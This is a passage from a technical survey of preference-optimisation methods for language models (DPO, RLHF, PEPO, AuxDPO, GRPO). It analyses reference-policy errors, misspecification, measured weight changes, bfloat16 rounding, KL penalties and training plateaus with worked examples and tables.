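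χPO's guarantee assumes that the responses in the dataset were drawn from π_ref. Developers often train on responses from other models, whose probabilities they can't compute. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, obtain pessimism from disagreement instead. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into L parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. After a correction that puts the L implicit rewards on a common scale, it gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest value that any of the L policies assigns. If one policy has learned to favour a flawed response by accident and another has not, the response stays rare.

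PEPO can sample without adding up the lowest values over all responses, which would be impractical. It draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability that depends on how much the others agree. It takes longer to answer prompts on which the policies disagree.

Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for tabular policies. In their proof, they restrict each of the L policies so that β times the margin between any two responses has absolute value at most 2R_max, where R_max is the largest possible true reward. Like the previous section's bound on reward gaps, this limits the quantities inside the logistic loss without bounding the parameters. PEPO improved on DPO in experiments on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, which the tabular theorem doesn't cover.

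### Errors inherited from the reference policy

Even with a perfect reward model, the optimal policy π* may still favour the worse of two responses. In the closed-form solution, the log-odds of two responses under π* equal their log-odds under π_ref plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the better response is a thousand times less likely than the other under π_ref (log-odds of −6.9). If the reward gap is 0.5 and β = 0.1, the log-odds under π* are −6.9 + 5 = −1.9. The better response's probability rises from 0.1% to 13%, but the worse of the two is still sampled 87% of the time. The better response becomes the more likely one only when β is below 0.072.

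Yang and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. For an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters at β = 0.1, they report that π* would give the preferred response the lower probability in 45.5% of pairs. The reference log-odds had a standard deviation of 47, while the reward gap divided by β averaged only 0.20. The average reward gap was therefore 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that people choose the preferred response 50.5% of the time. Rewards this small rarely change which response is more probable, so in most of the 45.5% of pairs, the reference policy already gave the preferred response the lower probability. That can happen because the preferred response is longer, since every extra token lowers a text's probability.

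DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in the example above, even though π* gives the preferred response the lower probability. This contradicts the paper's claim that the two are equivalent only if π* gives every preferred response the higher probability. With a reward gap of 0.5, 62% of people prefer the better response. The expected DPO loss is lowest where σ(βm) = 62%, which means a margin of 5 and log-odds of −1.9, exactly as at the RLHF optimum. The derivation uses only reward differences, and according to an appendix to the same paper, the substitution holds whatever the sign of the log-odds.

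The proof that the condition is necessary instead uses a pair whose label always favours the same response. For this pair, a policy with a larger margin than π* has a lower DPO loss. But the proof's expression for the change in loss doesn't involve the reference policy's log-odds, so the same argument would also rule out equivalence when the condition holds. The discrepancy comes from the unanimous labels, not from a poor reference policy, because such labels make DPO's optimal margin infinite.

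The practical concern remains despite this objection. Yang and colleagues made deliberately bad reference policies by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the dataset, then trained on the rest. On the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, DPO's length-corrected win rates were between 15% and 17%, while CPO, their variant with an added margin, scored between 24% and 28%. These results suggest that a bad reference policy harms DPO and that an added margin helps. They don't show that RLHF would have done better than DPO, because the comparison didn't include RLHF.

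### When the policy class can't express the reward

All of this assumes that the policy can represent π*. If it can't, DPO and RLHF may give different answers even with unlimited data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO then minimises

sum over pairs of n_ij · KL(p_ij‖q_ij),

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between responses i and j, p_ij is the true probability that people prefer i, and q_ij is the probability implied by the policy. If some policy in the class fits every pair exactly, the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO has to trade errors on some pairs against errors on others, and the counts determine the trade.

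Their example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0 (after subtracting a constant) and a uniform reference policy. The trained policy has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to (e^θ, e^(−θ), 1), so it can make the second response more likely only by making the first less likely. Its implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, which can't match the true rewards for any θ. The table gives the results for β = 10, where the policy stays close to the reference.

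| Pairs compared | θ | Probability of the best response | Average true reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 33.3% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| First and third only | 0.10 | 30.1% | 0.968 | 0.935 |
| First and second only | −0.05 | 35.0% | 1.017 | 1.009 |
| Second and third only | −0.20 | 40.2% | 1.073 | 0.941 |
| All pairs equally | −0.043 | 34.8% | 1.014 | 1.008 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.053 | 35.1% | 1.018 | 1.009 |

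If the data compare only the first and third responses, DPO correctly learns that people prefer the first. But it has to raise θ to express this preference, which makes the best response less likely and leaves the policy worse than before training. The outcome is nearly the same if the other pairs are present but rare. If the data compare only the second and third responses, the average reward is the highest in the table, but the policy moves so far from the reference that J falls below its starting value.

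This failure occurs without any of the difficulties in the earlier sections. The labels conflict, so the loss has a finite minimiser, and gradient descent converges to it even if the parameters aren't restricted to a compact set. The reference policy covers every response, and no policy can raise any response's probability by a factor of more than 3. Global coverage is therefore not enough for DPO to find the best policy, as Gopalan and colleagues point out.

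RLHF does better here because the example gives it the true reward. If its reward model were limited to the same single feature as the policy, fitting it would be the same logistic regression as DPO, with the same dependence on the counts. RLHF's advantage depends on a reward model that can represent preferences the policy can't.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty pushes these numbers towards combinations that leave the RLHF optimum unchanged to first order. In the example, the allowed adjustments raise the rewards of the first two responses equally. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and (1.5, 1.5, 0), which the adjustments account for. As long as the comparisons link all three responses, the fitted θ is −0.05 regardless of the comparison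 counts.

For general policies, this argument uses a linear approximation around the reference policy, which is accurate only when β is large. The method still did well in experiments with language models. When Gopalan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a general preference dataset, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

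## How does real training compare with the worst-case bounds?

In the runs researchers have measured, preference training and related forms of reinforcement learning move a language model's weights much less than the worst-case bounds allow. But those runs are short, so they don't show that the weights would stay bounded if training continued.

### How far do the weights move?

The earlier Adam bounds allow a 7-billion-parameter model to move by up to 610 in 2,000 steps at a learning rate η of 5 × 10^(−7), or by 84 if every coordinate moves by η per step. Measured changes are smaller. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a relative weight change of about 0.001 in the main layers after full reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model. In a LoRA run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the change was about 0.00015. No weight in either run moved by more than 1% of the standard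 deviation of its tensor's original weights.

If a typical weight has size 0.02, a relative change of 0.001 moves it by 2 × 10^(−5). Across 7 billion parameters, that is a distance of about 1.7, a fiftieth of the worst-case 84. If the steps had independent directions, 2,000 steps of size η would move a typical weight by about the same amount, since √2,000 × 5 × 10^(−7) is 2.2 × 10^(−5). The comparison is rough because the measured run may have had a different learning rate and length. If the steps do behave like a random walk, the distance grows without limit, like √T.

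In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) counted how many weights changed between public checkpoints from before and after training with DPO, PPO and similar methods. They treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 10^(−5), and found that 68.5% to 96% of weights had not changed. The figure was 81.4% for an 8-billion-parameter DPO model and 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps. These shares depend on the tolerance. For one PPO model, lowering it to 10^(−8) reduced the unchanged share from 81% to 52%.

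Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that this kind of training updates a small subnetwork. When they retrained a DPO model with every weight outside that subnetwork frozen, 94% of the weights matched those from ordinary training, and all matched to within 10^(−4). *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) instead attributes the unchanged weights to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. It reports that training in 32-bit precision gave identical performance with no sparsity in the updates.

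Later counts also disagree. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test adjusted to the precision of bfloat16 and finds 36% to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. It finds 68.3% unchanged in a model based on Qwen3-14B, whereas *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds only about 2% unchanged in every Qwen3-14B variant it examined. Different tests for a changed weight could account for the gap. None of these counts measures how far the parameters moved, because a few weights could move a long way while the rest stay still.

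### Rounding can stop the weights

The spacing between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows with their size. Near 0.02 it is about 0.00012, so a stored weight changes only if the update exceeds half of that, about 0.00006. A total movement of 0.00002 would usually leave the weight unchanged.

Whether small updates accumulate depends on how training stores the weights. In the standard setup, the optimiser keeps a 32-bit master copy, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that updates build up there until they cross a rounding boundary. Without a master copy, training loses small updates, and *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) calculates that weights larger than roughly 256η to 512η never move if an Adam step is about η.

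Rounding prevents weights above about 3,700η (0.0019 at η = 5 × 10^(−7)) from moving, even at Adam's worst-case step of 7.3η. Smaller weights can grow only to about this size. Leaving weight decay aside, rounding therefore keeps the parameters in a bounded region that doesn't depend on the number of steps. But the weights may stop where the gradient is still substantial rather than at a minimum, as they can when the step sizes shrink too fast.

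Rounding can also make the policy that generates responses differ from the one the optimiser updates. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) studies systems that train a 32-bit master copy of the weights but sample from a bfloat16 copy. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 10^(−6), only 0.3% to 0.7% of the sampling weights changed at each step. A steadily drifting weight took 50 to 200 steps to cross a rounding boundary. If the learning rate decays to zero, the sampling copy can stop changing while the master copy still changes. Proofs for the policy stage assume responses come from the current π_θ, which is only approximately true in such a system.

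### Gradient norms and clipping

Shenfeld and colleagues clipped gradients at norm 1 in their language-model experiments and found that changing this threshold had no significant effect. Mukherjee and colleagues used a threshold of 10 in one of their setups. Neither paper reports how often gradients exceeded the threshold, so we can't tell from the thresholds how large the gradients were.

The lack of an effect is unsurprising with Adam or AdamW, whose steps barely change when every gradient is multiplied by the same constant. The constant cancels when the optimiser divides the running average of the gradients by the square root of the running average of their squares. Clipping at every step can therefore make little difference if it shortens all the gradients by a similar factor. It matters more when one gradient is much longer than those at nearby steps.

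In the same experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues wanted an offline method that raises the probability of correct responses and lowers that of incorrect ones. They first added likelihood and negative-likelihood terms directly, but training was unstable, so they used SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy and passes the difference between the two responses' scores through a logistic loss. They don't give a cause for the instability, but a likely one is that the direct loss has no lower bound. In the two-response example, that loss is −log p + log(1 − p) = −θ, which decreases without limit as θ grows.

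### Training without a KL penalty

A policy can stay close to its starting point without any KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. They rewarded only correct answers and trained for one epoch per run, at learning rates from 10^(−5) to 5 × 10^(−5). As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but caused the model to lose more of its earlier abilities.

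To find out why, they compared four methods on the science task. A version of reinforcement learning that used only correct responses behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The methods that sampled from the current policy reached the same accuracy at a much smaller KL, and this sampling mattered more than the use of incorrect responses.

The KL on the new task also predicted forgetting better than weight changes did. In a small image-classification experiment, a quadratic fit to the forward KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% for the total absolute weight change and 58% for the spectral norm. Weight changes sometimes caused forgetting when they were small and sometimes caused none when they were large. For the language models, the KL fit explained 71% of the variation. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship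 in its language-model runs, with a correlation of 0.52.

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and suitable policy classes, policy gradient converges to the perfect policy closest in KL to the starting policy. The proof assumes that each update fits the policy fully to its own correct responses, which an ordinary gradient step doesn't do.

Sampling from the current policy may favour solutions near the starting policy, but it does not generally find the nearest one. Suppose the starting policy gives two correct responses probabilities of 40% and 10%, and an incorrect one 50%. The closest policy that is always correct keeps the 4:1 ratio, at 80% and 20%. With one logit per response and small gradient steps, each correct response's logit rises at a rate equal to its own probability times the incorrect one's, so the ratio grows. By the time the incorrect response has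 fallen to 1%, the correct ones are at 95.8% and 3.2%. The KL from the starting policy is then 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a policy with the same accuracy and a 4:1 ratio. If training continues, the probability of the second correct response approaches zero.

Mukherjee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model using GRPO and found that 69.8% of the weights were unchanged with the KL penalty and 68.8% without it. Neither paper reports that removing the penalty made training collapse. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, also drops the penalty, but it changes the clipping range and the selection of prompts too, so its results don't isolate the penalty's effect.

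Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. A learned reward model gives the policy more errors to exploit, so success on mathematics without a KL penalty does not show that the penalty is unnecessary in RLHF. Early training may also look similar with or without the penalty, as it did in the two-response example with reverse KL.

### Resetting the reference policy

ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long training runs, keeps a KL penalty but periodically resets the reference policy to a recent copy of the policy being trained. Like DAPO, it also makes other changes, so its results don't show what the resets do by themselves.

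If training reaches the optimum before each reset of the reference policy, the closed form for π* implies that each stage multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β), up to normalisation. After k stages, the policy is the same as after a single stage with β/k, so ten stages at β = 0.1 are equivalent to one at β = 0.01. The penalty still limits each stage, but the limit on the total distance from the starting policy weakens with every reset.

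### DPO margins and likelihoods

In their work on preference variance, Guo and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with DPO for two epochs at β = 0.1. Margins rose quickly at first, then settled at different levels for different subsets of the data. But the learning rate followed a cosine schedule, which normally falls to a very low value by the end of training, so the margins may have levelled off because the steps became small. A longer run at a constant learning rate might have raised them further.

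A growing margin doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely. In *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) tracked log-probabilities while training a model with half a billion parameters. The preferred response's log-probability rose slowly and then fell, while the rejected response's fell throughout. Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred response's probability.

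The gradients show when it happens. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. One small DPO step changes the preferred response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − ⟨g_w, g_l⟩.

This expression is negative if g_l is longer than g_w and points in a similar direction. In Jian and colleagues' probe, it was positive at first and later became negative, which matches the rise and fall.

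Another experiment trained the model on five correct and five incorrect responses to the question "11 × 12 = ?". The correct responses became more likely on average. The response that had been most likely before training also became more likely, although it was in neither group. This fits the theory that DPO leaves the probabilities of unlabelled responses undetermined, but the experiment used only one question and a small model.

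One of their corollaries wrongly states that the preferred response's probability always changes at least as favourably as the rejected one's. DPO guarantees this only for log-probabilities, and only to first order, because the margin between them grows in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖². For example, if there is a single parameter, with g_w = 1 and g_l = 2, and the probabilities are 50% and 1%, the preferred response loses 25 times as much probability as the rejected one, even though the margin grows.

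### When a small gradient means a plateau

The policy gradient can be tiny far from the optimum as well as near it. In the two-response example with rewards 1 and 0 and no penalty, the gradient is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better response. If p starts at one in a million, gradient ascent with step size 1 takes about a million steps to raise it to 50%.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) relate training time to the reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses. In the example, this is also p(1 − p). They prove that raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the average reward variance at the start. The constant depends on factors including the response length and how fast the logits change with the parameters.

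A small gradient alone would not prove this, since the gradient might grow rapidly once training began. Razin and colleagues show that low reward variance also makes the higher derivatives small, which keeps the gradient from growing rapidly. The bound can be loose. When V is one in a million, V^(−1/3) is only 100, compared with the million steps in the example.

Training with a reward model can therefore be slow even if the model ranks every response correctly. Razin and colleagues prove that it can be arbitrarily slower than training with a far less accurate model, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the link between reward variance and training speed. The theorem applies to exact gradients with very small steps. Adam would largely cancel a uniform change in the scale of the gradient, but it can't help when training never samples the better response.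 If p is one in a million, a group of 64 responses has a 0.006% chance of including one. In groups without one, all the rewards are equal, so GRPO's estimate of the reward gradient is exactly zero.

For DPO, Guo and colleagues' bound uses preference variance instead, but it fails at the start of ordinary training, when every preference probability is 50%. In their proof, they draw two responses from the current policy and treat one as the winner regardless of quality, so by symmetry the contributions to the gradient cancel at that point. In labelled data, the winner tends to be the better response, so the contributions don't cancel. Low preference variance therefore does not prove that DPO has reached a plateau.

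The experiments still suggest that preference variance is useful for choosing prompts. Training loss fell faster and ended lower on the higher-variance half of the prompts than on the lower-variance half. But a reward model also supplied the labels, by picking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, so high-variance prompts probably produced pairs with larger reward gaps, which are easier to tell apart. On the AlpacaEval 2 chat benchmark, one model's length-corrected win rate was 36.2% with high-variance prompts and 34.8% with low-variance ones, with a standard error of typically 1 to 2 percentage points.

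### A guarantee compared with a real run

In Guo and colleagues' setup, two epochs on 60,000 comparisons with a batch size of 32 take 3,750 steps. The table compares this with the number of steps after which the strong-convexity argument guarantees a tenfold smaller error. It assumes a log-linear model with β = 0.1, features of norm at most 1, feature differences of norm 2 and a step size of 1/L = 100. The last column is for a direction in which the data provide a thousandth as much curvature.

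| Distance from the start | Largest z | Steps, strongest direction | Steps, weak direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 610 (Adam's worst case) | 122 | 5 × 10^52 | 5 × 10^55 |
| 84 (every coordinate moves by η per step) | 16.8 | 11 million | 11 billion |
| 1.7 (estimated from measured changes) | 0.34 | 1 | 2,400 |

With a radius of 84, the guarantee requires about 3,000 times as many steps as the run contains, even in the strongest direction. If the estimated distance replaces that radius, the rate depends mostly on how well the data cover each direction rather than on the radius.

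A real network is not log-linear, and its margins can change far more over a parameter distance of 1.7. But the curvature factor σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) depends only on z, which is β times the margin and is easy to record during training. If the largest |z| during a run were 5, the guarantee for the strongest direction would require about 85 steps, regardless of the parameter distance. For a neural policy, the guarantee would also require the second derivatives of the log-probabilities to be small enough to preserve this curvature.

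### Why is the gap so large?

| Possible reason | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Short runs | In one run, the unchanged share of weights fell and then levelled off near 80% | Measured for the share of weights, not for distance |
| Small steps | Adam limits each step, and measured weight changes are small | The limit is proved; how much of the gap it explains is conjecture |
| Pretrained starting point and familiar data | DPO left 81% of weights unchanged in a model already fine-tuned on similar data, but only about 7% in models that were not | Measured on a few models |
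| Early stopping | A loss with no finite minimiser would keep pushing the parameters outwards | Conjecture for language models |
| Milder curvature along the path | The worst case occurs at margins that a run may never reach | Conjecture |

The third row comes from Mukherjee and colleagues, who consider familiar data a main reason for the unchanged weights. They also found that about 91% of the weights stayed the same in supervised training on the model's own correct responses. Because they compared bfloat16 checkpoints, their counts show that familiar data produce smaller updates, but not that most weights receive no update.

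### Testing for boundedness

A direct test would continue training for ten or a hundred times the usual number of steps at a constant learning rate. It would record the distance from the starting weights in 32-bit precision, the distribution of margins, and the curvature along the update and in directions that the data barely constrain. Logging gradient norms before clipping would show how often they exceed the threshold.

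If the loss has a finite minimiser that training can reach, the distance and the margins should eventually level off, apart from noise. The distance would grow like √T under a random walk, and like log T under plain gradient descent on a log-linear policy with separable data. Adam could move faster, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. In the two-response example without noise, it would keep moving θ by about η per step until the gradient was no longer large compared with the constant in Adam's denominator.

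A second run could use the same prompts but give each pair several labels, with 10% of them reversed. At β = 0.1, a policy that can fit every pair has an optimal margin of 22, so its margins should settle near that value. If they settled in this run but kept growing with unanimous labels, the growth would likely be due to the loss having no minimiser when labels are unanimous.

No published run seems to track distance, margins and curvature together that far past the usual stopping point. Mukherjee and colleagues examined 21 checkpoints from one run, but they recorded the share of changed weights and the test accuracy. The levelling off they found is compatible with bounded weights, but also with a minority of weights that keep moving.
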